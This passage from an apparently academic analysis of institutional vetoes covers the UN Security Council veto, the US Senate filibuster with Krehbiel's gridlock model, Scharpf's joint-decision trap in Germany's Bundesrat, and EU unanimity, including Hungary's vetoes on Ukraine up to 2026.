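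The claim that the veto helps prevent war between the great powers is plausible but hard to prove. The UN came closest to such a war in Korea. The Council acted there while the Soviet Union was boycotting it, and troops under a UN flag ended up fighting Communist China, which did not yet hold China's seat. This suggests that acting without a great power's consent is dangerous. But nuclear weapons have also discouraged direct war between the permanent members, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the veto.

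Even if the argument is right, it justifies a much narrower veto than the one in the Charter. It fits Russia's veto on Ukraine in 2022, since no vote could have forced a nuclear power to retreat, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union needed to keep Italy out of the UN. Many vetoes have blocked measures that could hardly have started a war, even if defenders are right that great powers also fight for their allies. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three drafts that would have extended an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. The inquiry had already blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for some of the attacks, and its mandate expired after the vetoes.

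The United States has protected Israel in a similar way. It vetoed two draft resolutions on the war in Gaza, in June and September 2025, that all 14 other members voted for, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports that critics complain vetoes have paralysed the Council over Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

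These vetoes prevented the Council from acting, but the blocked resolutions might not have stopped the fighting. In March 2024, the Council passed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, with the United States abstaining, and the war continued. The charge of shielding is easier to establish for sanctions, inquiries and expert panels, because a veto directly blocks or ends a measure that would otherwise have existed.

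### Going to the General Assembly

In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had ended its boycott, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution allows the Assembly to take up a matter at once when a veto stops the Council from acting, and to recommend measures, including the use of force. The Council can call the Assembly into an emergency session by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. But the Assembly's recommendations are not binding.

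In 1956 vetoes blocked Security Council action on two invasions, and the General Assembly took up both, with opposite results. Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on their invasion of Egypt with Israel. On 31 October the Council voted seven to two, with Britain and France opposed, to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and British and French troops had left Egypt by the end of the year. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly also met on Hungary and demanded that Soviet troops withdraw, but they stayed.

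In 1956 the General Assembly's calls for withdrawal succeeded in Egypt but not in Hungary, mainly because the United States could put severe financial pressure on Britain and had no comparable hold over the Soviet Union. The Assembly also gave Britain and France a way to leave by sending peacekeepers, with Egypt's consent, to take over from their troops. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, by 141 votes to five, but the war continued.

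Gaston argues that the Assembly could now use its own powers to preserve MINURSO's work. New observers would need the cooperation of Morocco, which has welcomed the end of the old mission. Morocco also sees the Assembly as an opportunity. By its own count, more than two thirds of UN members support its autonomy plan, so the Assembly, which has no veto, might favour Morocco over Polisario.

### Making vetoes costly

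Since April 2022 the Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the debate cannot override the veto but ensures that members discuss it in public. In the debate on Iran, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on American strikes. The debate on Western Sahara opened on 10 November 2026. García (2026), in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, reports that Latvia said its vote for the American draft did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty. The Assembly took no new decision on the territory's status that day, and No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *Sáhara Occidental* (2026) announced a further session for 23 November.

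The debates have made governments explain themselves, but they have not visibly reduced vetoes. Permanent members blocked 20 draft resolutions in the 55 months after the rule began, compared with 15 in the 55 months before it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza produced many of these drafts, so the rule may have deterred some vetoes, but not enough to offset the effect of those conflicts.

In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily and jointly suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and more than 100 states have supported this. The same year, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group of smaller states wrote a code of conduct for all Council members, including elected ones. Its signatories, now more than 120, promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

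France and Britain have signed the ACT code. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1990, have not. The pledges therefore bind only the two permanent members that had already stopped using their vetoes. Even a signatory could argue that a particular draft was not credible, because no court or panel decides which drafts are.

### Changing the Charter

Amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any limit on its own veto. The only enlargement of the Council, in 1965, raised its membership from 11 to 15 and the votes needed to adopt a resolution from seven to nine, but did not change the veto.

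Some proposals would add veto holders. The African Union objects to the veto in principle, but wants it for new African permanent members as long as the existing permanent members keep theirs. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all want permanent seats, have offered not to use a veto for at least 15 years. These plans would make the Council more representative, but Tsebelis's theory implies that they would not make agreement easier.

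Another idea is to require two negative votes from permanent members instead of one. Vetoes have defeated 50 proposals since 2011, and in 34 of those cases only one permanent member voted against. If nobody had voted differently, a two-veto rule would have let all 34 pass, including the American draft on Western Sahara. In practice, China would probably have joined some of Russia's 22 solitary vetoes instead of abstaining. The United States cast all 12 of its vetoes in this period alone, so it would have lost the most from the change, which it would also have to ratify.

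## The filibuster in the US Senate

Senators filibuster a bill when they use debate or other delays to keep it from a final vote. Sixty of the 100 senators can end the debate by a procedure called cloture. The bill itself then needs only a simple majority, but 41 senators can usually block it by refusing to end debate. Unlike the veto in the UN Security Council, the filibuster could be abolished at any time by a simple majority of the chamber's members, but no majority has done so for ordinary laws.

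### How unlimited debate became a 60-vote rule

The Senate's first rules included a motion for the "previous question". The House later turned the same motion into a way for a simple majority to end debate. The Senate deleted it in 1806 while tidying its rulebook, at Aaron Burr's suggestion, as the National Constitution Center recounts. Senators had rarely used the motion and could debate it at length too, so it had done little to limit debate. But for the next 111 years the Senate had no formal way to end a debate while any senator wanted to keep speaking.

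In early 1917 eleven senators blocked a bill to arm merchant ships against German submarines by prolonging debate. After a public outcry, the Senate adopted a rule that let two thirds of those voting end a debate, a procedure called cloture. Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn’t Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation* reports that the Senate invoked cloture only five times between 1917 and 1962, a period in which Social Security and the Marshall Plan became law without it. Opponents of a bill had to keep talking to block it, and the Senate could do nothing else until they stopped, so senators saved the tactic for bills they cared about intensely.

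Obstruction became much easier in the 1970s, when the Senate's leaders began to run business on separate tracks, setting a filibustered bill aside while work on other bills continued. Opponents no longer had to speak for hours, and other senators no longer had a reason to press them to stop. Tracking was partly a response to the difficulty of outlasting a filibuster, which The Incidental Economist, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koger, explains had grown as senators traveled more.

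In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold for ending debate from two thirds of those voting to three fifths of all senators. At full attendance this cut the number needed from 67 to 60, but it also meant that opponents no longer had to attend the vote. If only 80 senators voted, 54 could end debate under the old rule, while the new one still required 60.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Action on Cloture Motions* records how often senators have tried to end debate. Grouped by decade, its figures are:

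| Years | Motions filed | Votes held | Times cloture succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917–1960 | 30 | 23 | 4 |
| 1961–1970 | 28 | 26 | 4 |
| 1971–1980 | 160 | 112 | 44 |
| 1981–1990 | 205 | 136 | 54 |
| 1991–2000 | 362 | 255 | 92 |
| 2001–2010 | 477 | 367 | 204 |

Figures from Brookings (2024) add up to 880 cloture votes in 2011–20, of which 715 succeeded. Many of these votes were on nominations, which have needed only a simple majority since the 2010s. By August 2022, the Senate elected in 2020 had held 40 cloture votes on legislation and more than 200 on nominations, according to the Pew Research Center.

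The table is good evidence that cloture became routine, but it does not count filibusters or show how many bills they blocked. The Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations* explains that leaders sometimes file a cloture motion when nobody is obstructing, and that a threatened filibuster may go unrecorded because leaders never bring the matter to the floor.

### Krehbiel's line of 100 senators

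Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) analyzes how the 60-vote rule affects policy. Suppose the senators' ideal points are 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 on a line from left to right, and the president's is 20. Everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. This example omits the House for simplicity.

The president will sign a bill that moves policy left from the right-hand side of the line, so the bill needs only the 60 votes for cloture. The easiest 60 senators to win over are senators 1 to 60, and the hardest of them to satisfy is senator 60, the filibuster pivot. If policy stands at 64, senator 60 will accept a move to 56 but no further. If policy stands at 56, only 55 senators want to move it left, five short of cloture.

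Moves to the right also face a veto. If policy stands at 30, the president vetoes any increase, and an override takes the 67 votes of senators 34 to 100. Senator 34 is therefore the veto pivot and will accept a move as far as 38. If policy stands at 45, the 55 senators who want to move it right are 12 votes short of an override.

No policy between 34 and 60 can move in either direction. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. It is the core of the game, as in Tsebelis's hospital example, except that here the decisive players are individual senators, determined by the voting rules. A president at 80 shifts the interval to the right.

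| President's ideal | Gridlock interval with the 60-vote rule | Gridlock interval if 51 votes could end debate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34 to 60 | 34 to 51 |
| 80 | 41 to 67 | 50 to 67 |

When a president at 80 succeeds one at 20, policies between 34 and 41 are no longer gridlocked. A policy at 36, for instance, can move as far as 46. Policies between 41 and 60 stay where they were. The model predicts a short burst of lawmaking after such a change, and then gridlock again, even if one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency. That party would need about 60 reliable senators to avoid this gridlock.

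Krehbiel tested the model on laws passed after the Second World War. Congress passed more major laws when elections had narrowed the gridlock interval, and legislators who switched sides between votes on the same bill tended to stand near the pivots. Other tests have been less favourable. Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg compared several models in 2003 and found that individual preferences alone did not explain gridlock well, while a model in which parties hold their members together did better. Researchers cannot directly observe where each existing policy lies on the line, so all such tests count laws and infer the rest. The model explains convincingly why a majority of 55 can fail, but it predicts only roughly how many laws a given Congress will pass.

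### Which minorities it has protected

The best-known users of the filibuster were Southern senators who defended white rule. The House passed a bill in 1922 to make lynching a federal crime, and Southern Democrats filibustered until its supporters gave up. They did the same to bills in 1935 and 1938. Neither of the two cloture votes in 1938 won even a simple majority, partly because some Republicans objected to limiting debate. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

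In 1946 a majority of senators voted to end debate on a bill against employment discrimination, but the rules required two thirds, and the bill died. The filibuster against the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lasted 74 days by the Brennan Center's count before 71 senators voted to end it. Sarah Binder and Steven Smith, in *Politics or Principle?* (1997), found that about half of the measures that filibusters killed between 1917 and 1994 concerned civil rights. They argued that serious reform would have come earlier without the supermajority rule. The political scientist Gregory Wawro told the Senate's rules committee that he found their argument convincing, but that the Senate still passed major laws on other pressing problems in those years.

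The filibuster did not protect Black Southerners, who needed protection far more than the senators who were filibustering. Most Black Southerners could not vote, and no Black American sat in the Senate between 1881 and 1967. Calhoun's proposed state veto would also have left Black Southerners unprotected.

Equal representation of the states makes the rule's effects harder to judge. In the 2020 census, the 21 smallest states had about 11 per cent of the population of the 50 states, and they elect 42 senators, enough to sustain a filibuster. But senators from Vermont and Hawaii rarely vote with those from Wyoming and Idaho, so real blocking minorities represent many more people, sometimes a majority. An opinion article in The American Prospect (2026) points out that Republican senators have represented most Americans for only two years since the 1950s, although they have often held most of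 the seats. A Democratic filibuster against such a majority lets senators who represent more people block those who represent fewer.

Defenders can point to recent cases in which the rule arguably protected vulnerable people. In March 2025, a bill to keep transgender women and girls out of women's school sports failed despite a 51–45 vote in its favour. Defenders also cite bargains. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* for 2021–22 lists an infrastructure bill that failed by 49 to 51, then advanced by 67 to 32 a week later, once negotiators had settled its contents. It also lists a gun safety law and a law protecting same-sex marriage. The marriage law passed with Republican votes after its sponsors added guarantees for religious organisations.

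These laws show that senators can reach 60 votes, but how much the filibuster contributed to them is less certain. Without it, a Democratic majority might have passed stronger versions of some of them. The marriage law is the best example for the filibuster's defenders, because the minority won protection for its members' beliefs without blocking the law.

### How much failure it explains

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee followed the majority parties' stated priorities from 1985 to 2018 and found that the parties failed to enact about half of them. When one party controlled the presidency and both houses, Curry and Lee attributed only about a third of the failures to the filibuster, which parties in that position often blame, and most of the others to disagreement within the majority. In 2017, for example, Republicans tried to repeal parts of President Obama's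 health care law under a procedure that needed only a simple majority, and lost by 49 votes to 51 because three of their own senators voted no.

This probably understates the filibuster's effect, since leaders may not prioritize something that has no chance of getting 60 votes. But some of the failures blamed on the filibuster would have happened anyway. A senator who dislikes their own party's bill can safely vote for it when everyone knows the other side will block it.

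In *Filibuster* (2006), Wawro and Eric Schickler reached a related conclusion about an earlier period. Before 1917, the Senate had no way to end debate by vote, yet narrow majorities still passed many important laws. Obstruction was exhausting, and senators who took it too far risked provoking the majority into changing the rules. The right to unlimited debate became a general 60-vote requirement only after senators could use it with little effort or risk.

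### Exceptions to the rule

Congress has exempted some business from the filibuster by law. Under the Budget Act of 1974, reconciliation limits debate on certain tax and spending bills, so they can pass by a simple majority. Republicans used it to pass their large tax law of 2025 in the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president breaking a tie. They could not use it for an election law, because provisions with no real effect on the budget do not qualify.

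The majority made the other exceptions itself. The written rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on changing them, but a majority can get round this with what senators call the nuclear option. A senator raises a point of order that contradicts the rule, and the presiding officer rejects it. The majority then votes to overturn that decision, which sets a binding precedent.

In 2013 Democrats allowed a simple majority to end debate on nominations to most offices and courts, and Republicans extended this to the Supreme Court in 2017. Presidents whose party controls the Senate can now appoint judges for life without any votes from the other party. In September 2025 Republicans also allowed the Senate to consider many nominees together by simple majority. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* for 2025–26 records that on 11 September a motion on the new procedure failed with 52 votes in favour,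 then succeeded with 53 later that day, after the change of precedent. A week later the Senate confirmed 48 nominees in one vote.

As a result, a bare majority can now cut taxes and fill the courts, but it cannot pass most new regulations or protect voting rights. This suits a party that mainly wants lower taxes and conservative judges better than one that wants new federal programmes. PolitiFact gives a similar reason why Republicans have historically valued the filibuster more than Democrats have.

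### Why majorities keep it

Binder and Smith argued that the filibuster survived because inherited rules let a minority block reform. Wawro and Schickler replied that a determined majority could always have found a way, so its survival meant that most senators accepted it. The exceptions that Senate majorities made to the filibuster in 2013, 2017 and 2025 strongly support Wawro and Schickler.

It is still puzzling that senators accept the filibuster. In Krehbiel's model, senators in the middle of the line would gain from abolishing it, because policies now stuck at 56 could move closer to them. But the model covers one decision at a time, and senators expect to be in the minority one day. The rule also gives individual senators leverage over bills they care about and spares moderates from casting the deciding vote on their own party's most divisive plans.

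Most politicians do not treat the filibuster as a matter of principle. In 2021 and 2022, Democrats wanted to get around it to pass voting rights bills, and Republicans defended it. Two Democratic senators joined the Republicans to defeat the attempt. By 2026, President Trump wanted Republicans to abolish the filibuster to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to vote, and Democrats were using it to block the bill. The Republican senator Mike Lee warned in 2021 that abolition would be bad for the country, but changed his position in 2026 after the bill stalled, according to Raw Story's *'Nuclear' scenario looms as 'cataclysmic' change to Senate rules mulled*.

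Lee also suggested making opponents talk until they gave up, as they had to before the 1970s. The Republican leader, John Thune, rejected this as unworkable. The 47 Democrats could have taken turns speaking, while the majority would have had to keep enough members nearby to maintain a quorum.

### Shutdowns and the 2026 midterms

Funding bills usually need 60 votes too, and they have a deadline. On 29 September 2025, two days before the government's funding ran out, a bill that would have automatically continued funding to prevent shutdowns failed by 37 votes to 61. Democrats then refused to support a temporary funding bill unless Republicans extended health insurance subsidies that were due to expire at the end of the year. Between 1 October and 4 November the Senate held 12 votes on ending the filibuster of that bill. A majority voted yes each time, but it never reached 60 votes.

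Trump demanded that Republicans abolish the filibuster, but Thune said they did not have the votes, as The Texas Tribune reported. On 9 November eight members of the Democratic caucus dropped their opposition in return for a promise of a vote on the subsidies, and the motion passed 60 to 40, with exactly the votes it needed. On 11 December the Democrats' subsidy bill received a majority of 51 to 48 but failed because it also needed 60 votes. The filibuster had let Democrats close much of the government for six weeks, but the subsidies still expired.

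The midterm elections of November 2026 reversed the parties' positions again. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), they need 51 votes to change the rule, since Vice-President Vance would break a tie against them. So they can lose five of their own members, and at least four already oppose abolishing the filibuster outright. More limited changes, such as requiring opponents to speak or exempting certain subjects, seem to have wider support. Opponents of reform argue that the 60-vote rule encourages debate and gives the minority some power (Greene, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, 2026).

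Abolition would also gain Democrats little at first. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats are 11 votes short of the 67 needed to override him. With a president at 80 in Krehbiel's model, a bill that moves policy left against the president's wishes needs the support of senator 67 whether or not the filibuster exists, so abolition would only make it easier to move policy right. Democrats could still use a simple majority to send Trump popular bills and make him veto them in public, but they would no longer have the filibuster to protect them if Republicans won the next election. Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats had just chosen as majority leader, deflected a question about abolition on 1 December, according to *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026).

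## Germany's joint decisions and national vetoes in the European Union

In Germany, the governments of the 16 states, or Länder, vote on federal laws themselves in a second chamber called the Bundesrat, whereas US senators can vote against their governor's wishes. National governments vote on European Union (EU) laws in a similar way, through their ministers in the Council. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) argued that such arrangements tend to produce poor policies that the governments then cannot change.

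### How the trap works

The trap arises when central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. Even if the rules don't require unanimity, a small group of governments that will negotiate with each other for years may adopt it, because each fears that the others will outvote it one day.

The harm unanimity does depends on the reversion point, which is the outcome if governments fail to agree. Before they have a joint policy, each government remains free to act alone, so they agree to one only if they all expect to gain. Once they have a joint policy, it stays in force until they all agree to change it, even if only one government still wants it. Suppose twelve countries fix the price of wheat at 100, and then harvests improve and eleven of them would prefer 80. Those eleven could cut their prices if each country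 set its own, but under the joint policy all twelve keep paying 100 because the twelfth can block the change.

Scharpf's main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy. France had productive farms and wanted to sell food in Germany, while Germany wanted to keep the high prices its farmers depended on. Their compromise opened the market and kept prices high, and a fund bought whatever farmers could not sell. Farmers produced more and more, and the policy's cost rose from about 6 billion ECU (the unit of account before the euro) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, when it made up about 65 per cent of the Community's spending. Even a modest reform in 1984 required the threat of a British exit and the prospect that the money would run out.

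In Germany, joint programmes also encouraged overspending. Suppose a road costs 90 million, and the local, state and federal governments each value the political credit for building it at 40 million. None would build it alone. If they split the bill, each pays 30 million and still claims the full credit, so all three support it.

### Bargaining and problem-solving

Scharpf thought that whether unanimity led to bad policy depended on how the governments approached a decision. When they bargain, each compares a proposal with what it would get if the talks failed. When they solve problems together, they look for the option that best serves a common goal and use an agreed rule to share the costs.

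Members can still agree on a reform that would save the group 10 billion but cost one member 1 billion if the others compensate that member. But compensation is difficult when the loss is uncertain or is a loss of sovereignty rather than money. Members who distrust how costs are shared also have a reason to block good proposals until they get a better share, a hold-up problem also seen in land deals. In a confrontation, whoever prefers the status quo has the advantage because the others need that member's consent.

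Problem-solving requires trust, which Scharpf considered slow to build and easy to lose. He thought it came more easily to small countries with a shared sense of vulnerability, such as Austria and Finland. The German governments relied on simpler rules that gave each state the same amount per inhabitant, or at least no less than before. These rules avoided quarrels but made it hard to move money to where it was needed. When industrial areas began to decline, the federal government had to find extra money for them, because the regions that already received aid would not accept less.

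Governments stay in the trap because each way out would bring an immediate loss. In the 1970s the German federal government needed the Länder's help against unemployment and inflation. The Länder never flatly refused, but they often asked for more money or more control in return. The federal share of tax revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1983. Insisting on constitutional reform would have left urgent problems unsolved, so the federal government kept accepting the Länder's terms.

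Scharpf's standard of comparison was a unitary state of similar size and resources, so his claim is hard to test because nobody knows what farm policy such a state would have chosen. France and Germany protected their farmers before they had a common policy, so unanimity did not create the demand for subsidies. The governments took a long time to change the policy after most of them recognised its faults, which is better evidence for the trap.

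### Germany's reform of 2006

The Bundesrat can permanently block any law that requires its consent. It can only object to other laws, and the Bundestag, the other chamber, can override its objection. Before 2006, a federal law often required consent just because one of its clauses told the Länder how to administer it. The Bundesrat could then reject the whole law for reasons unrelated to that clause.

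A commission tried to reform this system in 2003–04, but the talks collapsed over education. Scharpf (2005), in *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?*, asked whether German federalism could reform itself. The following year a coalition of the two largest parties passed a reform with the required two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The Länder gave up some of their vetoes and gained sole power over subjects such as prisons, shop opening hours and their own officials' pay. They could also depart from many federal rules on administration, so they had less need to veto them.

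The Bundestag (2026) reports the share of laws that needed consent before and after the reform took effect in September 2006.

| Bundestag term | Laws needing consent | Times the Bundesrat refused | Bills that failed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 59.2% | 33 | 10 |
| 1998–2002 | 54.8% | 19 | 7 |
| 2002–2005 | 50.6% | 21 | 5 |
| 2005–2009 | 41.8% | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–2013 | 38.3% | 14 | 4 |
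| 2013–2017 | 35.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 2017–2021 | 37.8% | 4 | 1 |
| 2021–2025 | 34.7% | 7 | 2 |

The share fell by about a quarter between 2002–05 and 2009–13, the first full term under the new rules. Some supporters had hoped it would fall by half. It had already been falling before the reform, so the reform may not have caused the whole decline. The share did not fall further partly because the reform newly required consent for laws that impose substantial costs on the Länder.

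The Bundesrat's refusals of consent depended more on party politics than on the share of laws needing consent. There was only one refusal in 2005–09, when the two largest parties governed together, although more than 40 per cent of laws still needed consent. Refusals rose to 14 in the next term, when opposition-led states gained a majority of the Bundesrat's votes. Critics of the reform had predicted this, arguing that most of the laws it exempted from consent were uncontroversial.

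Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) point out that Helmut Kohl's last government (1994–98) passed more than 90 per cent of its bills, although nearly 60 per cent of them needed the consent of the Bundesrat, which the opposition led from 1996. This is good evidence that the Bundesrat did not paralyse German lawmaking. But the figure gives the same weight to a minor technical law as to a tax reform, and Kohl's two big tax reform bills were among the failures. It also leaves out what the government conceded to get its other bills passed.

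The reform may matter more now than the table shows, because most Länder have coalitions of federal government and opposition parties. In May 2025, these states held 57 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes. When the partners in a state coalition disagree about a federal law, they usually abstain. Consent and objections both require 35 votes in favour, so abstentions can block a law that needs consent and prevent an objection to one that doesn't. The Bundesrat objected to 22 laws in 2002–05, but the Bundestag overrode every objection. It objected to none between 2013 and 2025.

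Germany also ended some joint programmes, which suggests that the trap can be escaped. It took hospital finance out of joint funding in 1984 and university construction in 2006. But in 2019 it amended the constitution again to let the federal government help pay for digital equipment in schools, because the Länder needed the money. Joint funding had begun for much the same reason.

### From unanimity to majority voting

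The European Community's founding treaty provided for more majority voting from 1966. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from Council meetings for about seven months, partly to prevent this change. The dispute ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise, which said that governments would try to find a solution acceptable to all when a decision affected a member's very important interests. France added that talks must continue until all members agreed, and the other five members recorded that they did not accept this condition. The compromise never became law, but for almost two decades ministers seldom held a vote that a government strongly opposed.

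The limits of the Luxembourg compromise became clearer in the 1980s. In 1982 Britain invoked it to block a decision on farm prices because it wanted a lower contribution to the budget, but the other governments outvoted it. When Germany invoked the compromise in 1985 against a cut in cereal prices, the others did not outvote it. The contrast suggests that governments were more willing to respect a veto when a country objected to the decision itself than when it was trying to win something else, although Germany's influence may also have mattered.

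The Single European Act of 1986 introduced majority voting for most laws needed to complete the common market. Scharpf doubted that this would change much, because governments shared an interest in keeping their vetoes. His view now looks too pessimistic. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *List of the Articles Coming Under Qualified Majority Voting*, the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, extended majority voting to 44 more treaty articles, bringing the total to 113. The Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* explains that the Council now uses majority voting for about 80 per cent of its legislative work.

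Courts can also offer a way out of the joint-decision trap by changing the reversion point. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not ban a French liqueur for containing too little alcohol. A country that wanted to keep its own product rules could no longer count on keeping foreign goods out by blocking a common standard, so it had more reason to negotiate one. *What have we learned* (Scharpf 2001) later examined Europe's ability to solve problems in different policy areas. Exporting countries have a common interest in product standards, but rules on factories or welfare divide rich members from poor ones, which fear higher costs. The handbook chapter *Fritz W. Scharpf, “The Joint-Decision Trap”* concludes that the trap explains important parts of European decision-making but by no means all of it.

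#### Who can block a majority decision

A qualified majority requires 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block a decision. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population between them.

Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent of the population, so the other 24 members fall well short of 65 per cent. The three still need another member, such as Malta, to block a decision. The 13 smallest members can also block one, although together they have only about a tenth of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because it does not count towards either threshold.

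#### How often governments still agree

Governments usually agree even when they could outvote each other. Dorothee Heisenberg found in 2005 that the Council had taken about four fifths of its decisions between 1994 and 2002 by consensus. Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann calculated that Britain was on the losing side in 2.6 per cent of Council votes in 2004–09 and 12.3 per cent in 2009–15, when no other government lost as often.

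These figures make the Council look more harmonious than it is. The Council's chair can delay a vote on a proposal that would fail, and a government that expects to lose may settle for a few amendments and vote in favour. Such agreement differs from agreement under unanimity because a government that the others can outvote has to accept what they offer. Scharpf suspected that consensus works better when stubborn minorities know that a majority vote is possible.

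### Vetoes on Ukraine and Russia

EUR-Lex's *Unanimity* notes that the treaties list every subject on which the Council must be unanimous. The main ones are foreign policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and revenue, indirect taxes, and parts of social security and police cooperation. An abstention does not block a unanimous decision, so a government that wants to stop one must vote against it.

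Under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, Hungary used this power repeatedly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

| When | What Hungary opposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | A ban on Russian oil, and sanctions on Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church | The EU exempted oil delivered by pipeline and left Kirill off the list |
| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies | Hungary accepted both, while the EU froze €6.3 billion of its funds instead of a proposed €7.5 billion and approved its plan for €5.8 billion more |
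| December 2023 | The start of membership talks with Ukraine | Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved them |
| December 2023–February 2024 | €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | Hungary accepted the aid in return for a yearly debate on it |
| January–March 2025 | The renewal of sanctions on Russia | Hungary accepted a statement on energy security in January, and the EU removed several names from its list in March |

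The deal of December 2022 is the clearest case of issue linkage, in which a government consents on one subject to gain something on another. Hungary linked a loan to Ukraine with a tax on companies, apparently only because the other governments badly wanted both. Their main leverage was that a qualified majority could withhold EU money from Hungary over concerns about corruption. The approved €5.8 billion also came with conditions, so Hungary gained less than the headline figures suggest.

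Hungary's gains a year later are harder to determine. The day before the December 2023 summit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, released about €10 billion it had withheld from Hungary, saying the country had met its conditions for independent courts. Many members of the European Parliament suspected the money was part of a deal, and the Parliament took the Commission to court over the release.

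Smaller and less isolated members have done the same. In 2020 Cyprus held up sanctions on Belarus for weeks because it wanted a firmer line on Turkey. Linkage can also help everyone. According to Scharpf, Germany accepted an expensive farm policy in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, from which it expected to gain. Without that deal, there might have been no Community. But a government that blocks a decision it doesn't mind mainly offers to stop blocking, whereas a government that makes a deal like Germany's gives up something of its own.

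Sanctions give a veto holder an extra advantage because they expire unless they are renewed. The EU renews its main economic sanctions on Russia every six months, and any member state could end them by refusing. Russia ended the UN's panel of experts on North Korea in the same way in 2024, by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

### Ways round a veto

The mildest workaround is constructive abstention. In foreign policy, a government can abstain and formally declare that it will not apply a decision, while accepting that the decision binds the EU. EU Monitor's *Council decides by unanimity* explains that the government must then not impede the decision. Hungary abstained in this way in 2022 when the EU set up a training mission for Ukrainian soldiers. The procedure works only when the dissenting government is willing to let the others go ahead.

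An exemption works similarly, except that the government usually votes for the decision in return. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the condition that Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia would not share the cost. From March 2025, the leaders had also published several statements on Ukraine on behalf of the 26 members other than Hungary. Such statements show what most governments support, but 26 leaders cannot open membership talks or renew sanctions.

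The most forceful way around a national veto is to find another legal basis. The EU had immobilised about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets under sanctions that needed unanimous renewal, so a single government could have released the assets by refusing to renew them. On 12 December 2025 the Council banned the return of the money for as long as the threat to the EU's economy lasts. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban, which meant that releasing the assets would also require a qualified majority.

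Hungary called the decision unlawful. Supporters replied that returning the money would have helped finance the war and caused serious economic harm in Europe. The method weakens the protection unanimity gives, whether or not the courts accept the argument, because a government can lose its veto if the others find an article that lets a majority decide the disputed subject.

Majority voting did not settle what to do with the money. A week later, the leaders considered lending it to Ukraine. Belgium, where most of it is held, feared that it would have to pay if Russia won in court. The others might have been able to outvote Belgium but chose to borrow instead. They were more willing to override Hungary, which had few allies on the issue, than Belgium, which was usually cooperative and faced a large and specific risk.

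The EU can also suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously violates EU values, but only after all the other members agree that the violation exists. For years, Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other.

### Hungary after the election of April 2026

Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister. In early June Hungary dropped its veto on the first stage of Ukraine's membership talks, and all the members agreed to begin it, as Europa Liberă Moldova's *Ungaria nu se mai opune aderării Ucrainei la UE* reported. In return, Hungary secured recognition of its concerns about the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority, according to Jarábik's *Friends on Ukraine’s Terms?* (2026).

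This did not end the vetoes. The EU divides membership talks into six clusters of subjects. To open one, the members must approve a comparison of the candidate's laws with the EU's, settle a common position and then hold a conference with the candidate. All must agree at each step, so a government that lets one cluster open can still block the next. Within weeks, Magyar's government prevented a joint EU position and opposed opening all six clusters (Inkei, 2026, *Magyarország megakadályozta, hogy az EU egységes álláspontot rögzítsen Ukrajna csatlakozásáról*).

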